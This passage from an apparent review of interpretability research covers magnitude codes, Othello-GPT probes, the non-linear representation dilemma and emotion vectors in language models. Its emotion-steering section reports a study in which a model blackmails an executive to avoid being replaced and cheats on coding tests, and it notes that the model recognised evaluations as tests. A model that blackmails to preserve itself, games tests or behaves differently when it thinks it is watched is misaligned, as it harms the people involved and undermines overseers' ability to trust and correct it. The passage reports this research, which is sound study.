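| Linear, pairs | 17% | 23% |
| Onion | 63% | 90% |
| Spiral | 72% | 93% |

The spiral's advantage came mostly from the fourth position onwards, where the shrinking scales are close together and hard to tell apart. The spiral formula has fewer parameters than the onion formula, so extra flexibility doesn't explain the advantage. Adding rotation to a purely decaying scale raised success from 64% to 72%, but adding it to the original onion scale lowered it from 65% to 62%.

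The difference between the two codes is still modest. When both the original and the intended word were real, each intervention succeeded more than 99% of the time. A less constrained version, which assumed no regular relation between positions, succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the spiral. So a steady rotation is a good approximation of what this network does, but it leaves some of the pattern unexplained. Success rose from 72% to 87% when the experimenters left out made-up words containing three-phoneme combinations absent from the training words. Tests on random sequences of symbols couldn't have shown this dependence on the language.

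Rotation makes the code more accessible to linear methods. If the same phoneme points in almost perpendicular directions at the first and sixth positions, a linear probe has some chance of telling the two positions apart. An onion and a set of separate subspaces may therefore be two ends of a range, with the spiral between them. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the rotation grows towards a right angle in larger networks. They studied only one trained network, so this remains a conjecture.

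The researchers also looked for the same pattern in the human brain. Twenty patients with electrodes implanted for epilepsy monitoring listened to 152 short sentences. The researchers analyzed recordings from 59 electrodes in nine of these patients, all in an area of the cortex that processes speech sounds. Here too, the change in activity from one phoneme to the next shrank over the course of the word, with a correlation of −0.38 between size and position. Later phonemes are easier to predict, which could by itself weaken the response, but the decline remained when they compared phonemes of similar predictability.

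This is weak evidence for an onion or a spiral in the brain. The recordings show responses to sounds as they arrive, and nobody altered those responses to test whether the brain uses their size to keep track of order. Neurons often respond less as stimulation continues, which might produce a similar decline. The data were also too limited to test for rotation, which distinguishes the spiral from the onion.

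### What normalisation does to magnitude

Transformers seem poorly suited to magnitude codes because a layer usually normalises an activation vector before processing it. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) breaks the standard method, LayerNorm, into three steps: subtract the average of the entries, scale the result to length one, and multiply it by the square root of the number of dimensions. Llama models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. With either method, if a network stored something only in the total length of the vector, the next layer couldn't read it.

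However, an onion code depends on relative sizes, which normalisation mostly preserves. After rescaling to length one, the state for "ab" has 0.995 of a and 0.0995 of b, still in a ratio of ten to one. Some repetitions are lost. For example, the states for "aa" and a single a both become exactly one unit of a. Including a constant component in the vector avoids this loss. With a constant 1 in a third direction, the two states are (1.1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1), which point in different directions and so remain distinct after normalisation.

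Normalisation might even help with peeling. The onion probe contains a LayerNorm step, which Csordás and colleagues kept because it made training much faster. It may do so by enlarging the small remainder after each subtraction, so that the classifier receives each token at a similar size.

Transformers without position embeddings, the vectors that normally tell a transformer where each token is, provide a real example of a ratio that survives normalisation. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) analyses such a network before training. At position m, attention averages over roughly m tokens, so the variance of its output falls in proportion to 1/m. The network then adds this output to the token's own vector, whose variance is the same at every position. Normalisation gives the sum a fixed size but preserves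 the proportions of its two parts. With the paper's settings, its formula implies that attention supplies over 99% of the variance at the first token and about 32% at the 512th.

In a trained model, the same decline appeared in the lowest layer but not in the higher ones. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, trained small transformers on tasks such as addition and reversing digits. They found that vector length was generally a poorer guide to position than the similarity between neighbouring vectors. In one trained network, the order of the lengths was reversed in the last layer.

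### Later evidence from language models

Other researchers have compared the direction and length of vectors in ordinary transformers. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on vectors rescaled to length one did about as well as probes trained on the originals, while probes given only the length performed near chance. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports a similar result for grammar. The best probe for the links between words in a sentence scored 77.6% on the original vectors and 77.4% on normalised ones.

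These results are evidence against the simple idea that a vector's length encodes a concept, but they are much less informative about onion codes. In the two-token example, "ab" and "ba" have exactly the same length, and so do "aa" and "bb". A probe given only the length would therefore be at chance for both tokens, even though magnitude distinguishes the two positions. A test for an onion code has to compare the sizes of components within the vector.

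The length of an activation vector can also affect a model's behaviour without encoding anything in particular. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) changed either the direction or the length of activation vectors in Pythia, a family of open language models, moving each vector the same distance in both cases. Changing the direction harmed next-word prediction far more, but changing the length harmed subject-verb agreement more. For one moderate change, accuracy on agreement fell from 89.5% to 69.1% when they changed the length, but only to 87.9% when they changed the direction.

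This doesn't show that the length stores grammatical number, because stretching a vector also changes how much its existing contents count relative to what later layers add, and that could disrupt a delicate grammatical judgement. Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models that use RMSNorm.

Information can also seem lost when it is still present but at a scale the readout isn't suited to. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) describes this in a T5 model, an older transformer from Google, where words seemed to become unreadable near the end of the model. Applying the model's own final normalisation before the readout improved recovery by 21 percentage points at one layer and 38 at the next.

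None of this shows an onion code in a transformer. Lee and colleagues' 2026 survey lists GRUs as the only networks with concentric representations, and most of its transformer counterexamples to the strong linear hypothesis are circles or spirals.

State-space models such as Mamba are a more natural place to look because, like GRUs, they compress past inputs into a state of fixed size. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh et al., 2025) found that the influence of recent inputs decays exponentially in two Mamba models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and that a small set of channels preserves the earliest tokens. Exponential decay provides the graded magnitudes that an onion needs, but the channels that preserve early tokens look more like the dedicated units of the large GRUs.

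*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes a recall circuit that doesn't need to store tokens at different magnitudes. The state is a sum of stored tokens, each multiplied by a key vector, and the model retrieves a token by matching the direction of its key. In *Retrievit* (2026), models with state-space layers arrange the embeddings of position tokens along a spiral in a few dimensions. The spiral is similar to the curve that represents character count, but it shows how the models represent position labels rather than how they store a sequence in their state.

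## What a more flexible readout proves in Othello and untrained networks

When a linear probe fails, a nonlinear one may fail too, as an MLP probe did on onion codes. In a transformer trained on the board game Othello, a nonlinear probe worked almost perfectly, but the researchers drew the wrong conclusion from it about how the network stores the board. Experiments on untrained networks later showed a more basic problem with flexible methods, which can succeed even when the network has learned nothing.

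### Reading the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another disc of its own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input consists only of lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc and no description of the rules or the board. Its top prediction for the next move was still illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained on games with only three of the four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02%).

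Li and colleagues tested whether the network represents the state of the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong, compared with 26.7% for linear probes on a network with random weights. An MLP probe got only 1.7% wrong, compared with 25.4% on the random network.

They then tested whether the network uses this information. They used gradient descent to adjust the activation vector until the MLP probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. Without the intervention, the average was 2.68. The method worked even for boards that can't arise in a real game (0.06 errors, against 2.59). Li and colleagues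 concluded that the network uses an internal representation of the board that appears to be nonlinear "in an essential way".

The first conclusion has held up, but the second hasn't. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same network using probes that labeled discs "mine" or "yours", for the current player or the opponent, instead of black or white.

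| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The new probes also made intervention simpler. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer, without gradient descent. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the 0.12 from the nonlinear method. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc from the network's representation of the board, with an average of 0.02 errors compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear method.

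### One square under two labels

Take a square with a disc on it. Let m be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let t be +1 on odd-numbered moves, when black counts as mine, and −1 on even-numbered moves, when white does. The colour is then

colour = m × t,

where +1 means black and −1 means white.

| Move | Disc | m | t | m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Odd | White | −1 | +1 | −1 |
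| Even | Black | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Even | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |

If a disc stays black from one move to the next, m changes sign even though the colour doesn't. On a plot with m and t as axes, black discs lie at two opposite corners of a square and white discs at the other two. No straight line separates the colours, and if the four cases are equally common, the best linear estimate of the colour is zero at every corner. A linear probe for "mine" avoids this problem because it only has to read m.

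This explanation also predicts that a linear colour probe should be right about 75% of the time. The board starts with four discs and gains one with each move, so about half of the squares are empty on average over a whole game. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 50% + 25% = 75%. Nanda and colleagues measured that accuracy, which is a little below the 79.6% in the earlier study. The linear probes had apparently learned which squares were empty and very little about colour.

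An MLP can multiply m by t, so it could recover the colour. But the network doesn't need to do this multiplication. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the legality of a move depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. The same study found that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" succeed even in a one-layer Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to every other move, which would help the network distinguish the two players' moves.

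The original linear result was therefore a false negative. The model did represent the board linearly, but the probes were trained to predict each disc's colour rather than its ownership. The MLP's success then seemed to confirm that the code was nonlinear, when only the relation between the code and the researchers' labels was nonlinear. The interventions couldn't reveal this mistake because t is fixed on any given move, so changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing it from mine to yours. Training separate linear colour probes on odd and even moves is a simple check that would probably have revealed it, since colour and ownership match exactly within either group.

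Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions". In their example, a network that computes gravity has a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. This is a nonlinear code for distance but a linear one for squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. Whether a code counts as linear therefore depends partly on which variable we name.

The MLP probe was still useful because it gave evidence that the network represents the board. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work it out from any vector that preserves the moves, even if the network never did. That is unlikely here, because the same MLP did badly on a network with random weights.

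### Matching a network to an algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions also have this problem if the method for choosing them is flexible enough, even though interventions test what the network does rather than what a probe can compute.

They study causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The network counts as implementing it if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding part of the network always lead to the same output. In one of their tasks, a sentence introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and then describes Kristi giving something to someone, whom the model should predict to be "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm outputs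 the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA.

Researchers test such a hypothesis with interchange interventions:

1. Choose two sentences, a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the variable the value it has for the source, and note the answer.
2. Run the network on both sentences. In the activation vector for the base, replace the part that should hold the variable with the same part from the source.
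3. Let the network finish, and check whether it gives the algorithm's answer.

The share of pairs for which it does is the interchange intervention accuracy.

For the second step, researchers need to know which part of the activation vector holds the variable. An alignment map φ specifies this. It is an invertible function that turns the vector into an equally long list of new coordinates, some of which belong to the variable. Researchers swap those coordinates, then apply φ⁻¹ to get back to an ordinary activation vector. If φ changes nothing, the coordinates are individual neurons. If φ is a rotation, they can be any set of perpendicular directions, as in the linear searches in the recurrent networks. A nonlinear φ can also isolate variables that no flat subspace separates. Researchers usually train φ to make the interventions succeed.

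Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with sentences.
- Different inputs produce different activation vectors at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
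- The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. The second, for example, holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights if we ignore rounding.

The theorem is easier to understand if we think of φ as a lookup table. Because each input has its own activation vector, φ can give each input its own code. Swapping part of one code for part of another produces a combination that belongs to no real input, so φ can send that combination to whichever activation vector produces the algorithm's answer. Every intervention then succeeds because of the lookup table rather than because the network represents the algorithm's variable.

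### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem covers networks that solve the task, but the experiments also included networks that can't. Sutter and colleagues used models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and built their nonlinear maps from small invertible networks. Models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task with the names when their weights were random, before they had learned any language. The trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters can't do the task either, but the maps still matched the algorithm to them, with lower accuracy.

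In a second task, the network saw two pairs of objects, and the right answer was "yes" if the objects matched within both pairs or within neither. In a small trained network, linear maps worked well in the early layers but much less well in the third, which might suggest where the network carries out each step. Nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in all three layers, so this difference between layers disappeared. In a network with random weights, the most complex map still exceeded 80% accuracy.

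One algorithm was hard to match to the network. It copies the first object and does the rest in a single step, and accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the network preserved the object's identity but that the map was too small to use it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it.

Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task with the names after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was already almost perfect before this point and stayed so afterward. One- and two-layer maps became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

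Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps can miss variables that a network uses, as in the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues. But if they allow any map, they may find a variable whether or not the network uses it, so finding it is not evidence that the network does.

### Control tasks

Probing researchers had faced the same dilemma years earlier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on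 the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it was far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Penalising large weights and using less training data could also help, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, didn't reliably help.

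Low selectivity doesn't show that the property is absent. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, it leaves open whether the probe relied on something irrelevant. The control can also be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The random tags depend entirely on which word is present, and a language model's activations contain that information.

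A good control therefore has to offer the probe the same shortcut as the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether copying an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Vectors from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well using only a vector's position. One control kept this shortcut by shuffling labels only among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

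*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who has only the activations, rather than by its accuracy. A probe that has to memorise a large table needs more bits, even if it ends up equally accurate, so the score reflects how hard the labels are to learn. Researchers don't have to adjust the probe's size to get a useful result, as they do with selectivity.

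These methods can detect when a probe memorises, but they wouldn't have corrected the interpretation of Othello-GPT, because the MLP probe recovered real information about the board and only the labels were wrong.

Researchers also use nonlinear probes to check for information that a linear probe may have missed. In one comparison in *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe scored 56.0% and an MLP scored 52.5%, so linearity probably wasn't why the linear probe did poorly. This check is useful, but it only rules out codes that an MLP could learn.

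### Simpler maps and new inputs

An untrained network is also a useful control for alignment maps. The eight-layer map's perfect score on the trained Pythia model means little, because the map does equally well with random weights. The linear map is more informative, since its accuracy roughly followed the model's own during training. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards a linear interpretation of the task, but that they can't formally justify the intuition. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so it may have learned part of the solution itself.

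Because there is no agreed point at which a map becomes too complex, reporting results for a range of maps, on both trained and untrained networks, seems better than choosing one. But the untrained score isn't a reliable minimum, because the smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the models' activation vectors had become crowded into a few directions late in training, which made the information harder to extract with a map.

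Testing on new inputs is a better way of detecting a lookup table. In the main experiments, the nonlinear maps worked on sentences outside the training set. But when Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, test accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than where the model represents their order.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) base their reply to Sutter and colleagues on this distinction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose definition of "implementing a computation", almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence that the network implements the algorithm, in a minimal sense, if some map gives perfect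 control over the network's outputs. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs that weren't used to find the match.

For example, a child might correctly judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces match. If the child uses a general notion of "same", they should also succeed with arrows. If they fail, that explanation was too broad. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would succeed on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

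They don't require linear maps, but they know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly. The weekday circle and the character-count curve each lie in a flat subspace that a linear map can isolate, so neither is an exception.

This reply seems right about lookup tables, and it gives researchers something to test. It helps less when two descriptions predict the same behaviour. In Othello-GPT, probes for colour and for ownership both work on new games, so ordinary new games can't show which variable the network uses.

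### False positives from linear maps

Linear maps can also produce false positives. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output, and make them look like one variable.

The first example concerns grammar. In English, a subject's number, but not its gender, determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". Suppose a model represents number along one axis, with −1 for singular and positive values for plural. Suppose also that a neuron records gender, with −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", but connects to nothing later in the network. A sentence about a man is then at (−3, −1), and one about a woman at (3, −1).

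If we now replace the man's component along the direction halfway between the two axes with the woman's, the man's vector moves by (3, 3), to (0, 2). The number coordinate is now positive, so the model predicts "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron.

In this example a rotation is enough, because the gender values are far apart. With smaller values, a linear map that can also stretch directions does the same. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the two kinds of input, another controls the output, and the inputs of each kind lie close enough together along the first direction. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

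The problem also occurs in trained models. Sutter and colleagues used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural in Pythia 1B. English has no such rule, but their second case is more plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for this carry, then replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly more flexible map produced this effect reliably, which rotations couldn't do. It also worked on held-out sums, so testing on new inputs of the same kind didn't expose the problem.

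Two further checks suggested that the map hadn't found a carry variable. First, the researchers moved activation vectors to many points in the plane that the map had selected. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answers changed along the perpendicular diagonal. For genuine subject-verb agreement in Pythia, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

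Second, they deleted the plane from Llama's activations. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.1%. The model can evidently add without the plane, even though changing the plane's contents changes the answer. This is strong evidence but not proof, because language models sometimes compensate for a deleted component.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not necessarily settle where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues still recommend trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check the geometry of what they find. Llama may still have a carry variable in some nonlinear form, and neither the failure of rotations nor the success of the more flexible map rules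 that out.

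## Searches for emotion in language models

Researchers have looked for emotion in language models mostly with linear tools. They have found a good deal, but these tools could still have missed some things, such as mixtures of emotions or a mood that lasts through a conversation.

### Vectors for 171 emotion words

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues searched for representations of emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. They began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, under instructions never to use the word or a direct synonym.

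The researchers then computed a vector for each emotion:

1. Run the model on the stories and average the activation vectors within each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average over all the stories for one emotion and subtract the average over all 171 emotions.
3. Remove the directions along which activation vectors vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues, because these could reflect something other than emotion.

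This is a difference-in-means method, so it returns one straight direction per word. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that it would return a direction for any set of labelled stories, including stories about hunger or sore muscles. The vectors therefore needed further tests.

In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a difference of one digit, raised the activation of the "terrified" vector in the later layers. The user is cheerful, so the vector's activation can't simply reflect the mood of the words.

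The vectors' two largest axes of variation also resemble those psychologists use to describe emotions. The first principal component, which accounts for about 26% of the variance, runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an older study of human ratings, it correlates with valence (how pleasant an emotion is) at r = 0.81. The second component, which accounts for about 15% of the variance, correlates with arousal (how calm or excited an emotion is) at r = 0.66. The psychologist James Russell proposed in 1980 that emotions form a circle around these two axes. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find the match surprising, since they would expect a simple word-embedding model to show something similar.

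### Effects on the model's choices

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, then converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rate higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to rate lower (r = −0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens that describe an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, while adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point gain raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 77%.

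Other tests used situations in which the model might misbehave. In one, an AI assistant learns from company emails that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In another, the model has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, but one of the test cases requires an impossible speed. The model can admit this or cheat with a shortcut that works only for the test cases. The table shows how often the model chose blackmail or cheating. The steering vector's length was 5% of the average length of an activation vector.

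| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with equally strong steering towards it. The blackmail results come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often and never blackmailed anyone.

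These effects depend on more than whether an emotion is pleasant. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. With "angry", blackmail peaked at a low steering strength and then declined, because at higher strengths the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that representations of emotion concepts drive a model to behave as a person influenced by the emotion would. They state that this does not imply any subjective experience, and that their study doesn't address whether language models could have it.

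### Replications in open models

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the geometric part of the study on Google's Gemma 2 27B, a base model trained to predict text but not further trained as an assistant. Hollowell followed the published method to generate 205,200 new stories with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and read Gemma's activation vectors at layer 31 of 46.

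The first component accounted for 26.7% of the variance and correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72. The second accounted for 13.4% and correlated with arousal at 0.67. With only 45 emotions, the differences from Claude's correlations could be due to chance.

Even so, Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated. The valence axis was stable across the later layers and with smaller sets of emotions, but the second component matched arousal only with the full set of 171 emotions, and only from about layer 27 on. In earlier layers, arousal was spread over several components. At layer 26, for example, the second component alone had an absolute correlation of 0.41 with arousal, while the best combination of the second and third reached 0.71.

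Hollowell also computed emotion vectors from Gemma's input embeddings, the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token before any layer runs. These emotion vectors already correlated with valence at 0.48, and the similarities between them were much like those at layer 31. Part of the geometry therefore reflects which words appear in which stories, much as the circle of months partly reflects word counts. The correlation with arousal was only 0.18, so most of the model's representation of arousal must come from its layers.

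A smaller replication, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), studied Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B using nine stories per emotion from each model. Valence correlations reached 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. Arousal correlations never exceeded 0.21 with Apertus's stories, but with Gemma's they reached 0.45 in one model and 0.41 in the other. Both models showed the difference, so it probably comes from the stories. Researchers who used only Apertus's stories might have concluded that neither model represents arousal.

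A search at one badly chosen layer could miss even valence, the easiest part of emotion to find. With the Apertus stories, the first component's correlation with valence in Gemma-4-E4B was 0.79 at layer 13 and close to zero by layer 18, although the overall arrangement of the emotions hardly changed. In Apertus, the correlation was close to zero throughout the first half of the network.

### What a single component loses

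In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked directly for the valence and arousal axes. They used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled as neutral or with any of 27 emotions. For each emotion, they subtracted the average activation vector for neutral comments from the average for that emotion. They also asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, then fitted a weighted sum of principal components to each set of ratings.

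The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns are the squared correlations, the share of the variation in the ratings that each method accounts for.

| | Best single component | Several components | Variation, single | Variation, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | r = 0.89 | r = 0.97 | 79% | 94% |
| Arousal | r = 0.54 | r = 0.87 | 29% | 76% |

A search that stops at the best single principal component recovers most of valence but misses most of arousal. The arousal axis that reaches 0.87 is a weighted sum of components, which is still one straight direction, so it is as linear as the single component that reaches 0.54 and linearity doesn't explain the loss. The search misses this axis because it doesn't coincide with any of the directions along which the emotion vectors vary most. A linear probe trained on arousal ratings can find it, but someone who inspects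 only the leading components probably won't.

The correlation with arousal also depends on the number of emotions. When Hollowell refitted the components on random sets of 27 emotions, the second component's median correlation with arousal fell from 0.67 to 0.43, reproducing the weak result. Fitting several components to arousal ratings raised the correlation to 0.89, close to the figure in Llama.

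A flexible fit to only 27 ratings can look better than it is, so it needs checking on other data. Sun and colleagues projected 44,728 single words onto the two axes and compared the results with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the difference to context, since a word by itself often doesn't show how excited anyone is. Steering gave better support for the arousal axis. Steering towards high arousal raised the rated arousal of the model's writing by 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5 and hardly changed its valence. Steering towards low arousal reduced rated arousal by only 0.16.

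### How circular is the circle?

The 27 emotion vectors lie roughly in a ring when plotted on the two axes, with joy and gratitude opposite sadness and grief. Sun and colleagues measured circularity by fitting a circle to the points and dividing their average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. The best scores were 4.08 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8, so the evidence for a ring is reasonable in Llama and weak in the larger Qwen model. The evidence for a plane with two meaningful axes is stronger than the evidence that the middle of the plane is empty.

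Unlike the axes of the weekday circle, each axis of the valence-arousal plane has its own meaning, so a probe for valence can measure how pleasant an emotion is without information about arousal. In Gemma 2 27B, the two leading components together account for 40% of the variance among the emotion vectors, so most of the variation among them lies outside the plane.

In *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) tested the effect of forcing emotions into a circle. They added a final block to several existing language models and trained it on texts labelled with 12 emotions. One training objective pushed different emotions apart, while another required the angles between emotions to match their positions on a circle from a psychological model of emotion. The table gives two scores for each objective, averaged over four datasets. Separation measures how well automatic clustering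 recovers the emotion labels, where 1 is perfect. Fit is the correlation with distances in the psychological model.

| Model | Separation, ordinary training | Separation, circular training | Fit, ordinary training | Fit, circular training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mE5 | 0.760 | 0.717 | 0.317 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.756 | 0.643 | 0.305 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.725 | 0.579 | 0.358 | 0.728 |

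Arranging the emotions in a circle made the representation look more like the psychologists' model, but it also made the emotions harder to tell apart, because twelve emotions spaced evenly around a circle are only 30° from their neighbours. In a space with enough dimensions, all twelve can be at right angles to each other. With few emotions, or after compression to a few dimensions, the circular version did about as well as the others.

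This experiment shows a drawback of representing emotions on a circle, but it doesn't show how ordinary language models represent them. It does suggest that a model that has to distinguish many emotions would benefit from using more than a flat ring, which is consistent with the 60% of variance outside the plane in Gemma.

A search can also fail for reasons unrelated to curvature. Before the extra training, clustering Llama's final activation vectors gave a separation score of only 0.094. Yamauchi and Aizawa conclude that the emotion information was latent, and that the vectors mainly reflected context and the next token. That is plausible, but the added block is a small nonlinear network and may have computed some of the emotion information itself.

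### A slight curve

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of curvature. Choi and Weber asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to name the emotion in GoEmotions comments and kept the activation vectors for correct answers. They then trained a linear classifier for each pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance between them, reasoning that emotions farther apart are easier to separate.

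They then drew two kinds of map from these distances. One preserved straight-line distances, and the other, Isomap, preserved distances along paths through neighbouring points, which lets it unroll a curved surface. If the emotions lay on a strongly curved surface, Isomap should do much better.

Unrolling the data kept neighbours together better than flattening it only when the map had a single dimension. In that case, a score for keeping neighbours together rose by a median of 0.161 in Gemma and 0.127 in Mistral. With two or more dimensions, the two methods generally differed by less than 0.03. Choi and Weber explain this by saying that the emotions form a V, with neutral at the bottom and the pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. Flattening a V onto one line can put the arms on top of each other, while unrolling it gives the order from unpleasant through neutral to pleasant.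 A flat map with two dimensions can hold the whole V, so unrolling makes little difference.

The path distances gave a similar result. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles, the ratio of path distance to straight-line distance ranged from 1.00 to 1.80 in Gemma and from 0.80 to 1.42 in Mistral. A path can't be shorter than a straight line, so the ratios below 1 show that classifier accuracy is only a rough stand-in for distance. Choi and Weber call the emotion spaces "almost Euclidean" and conclude that linear methods approximate them well. The V shape also appeared in Llama 3 70B.

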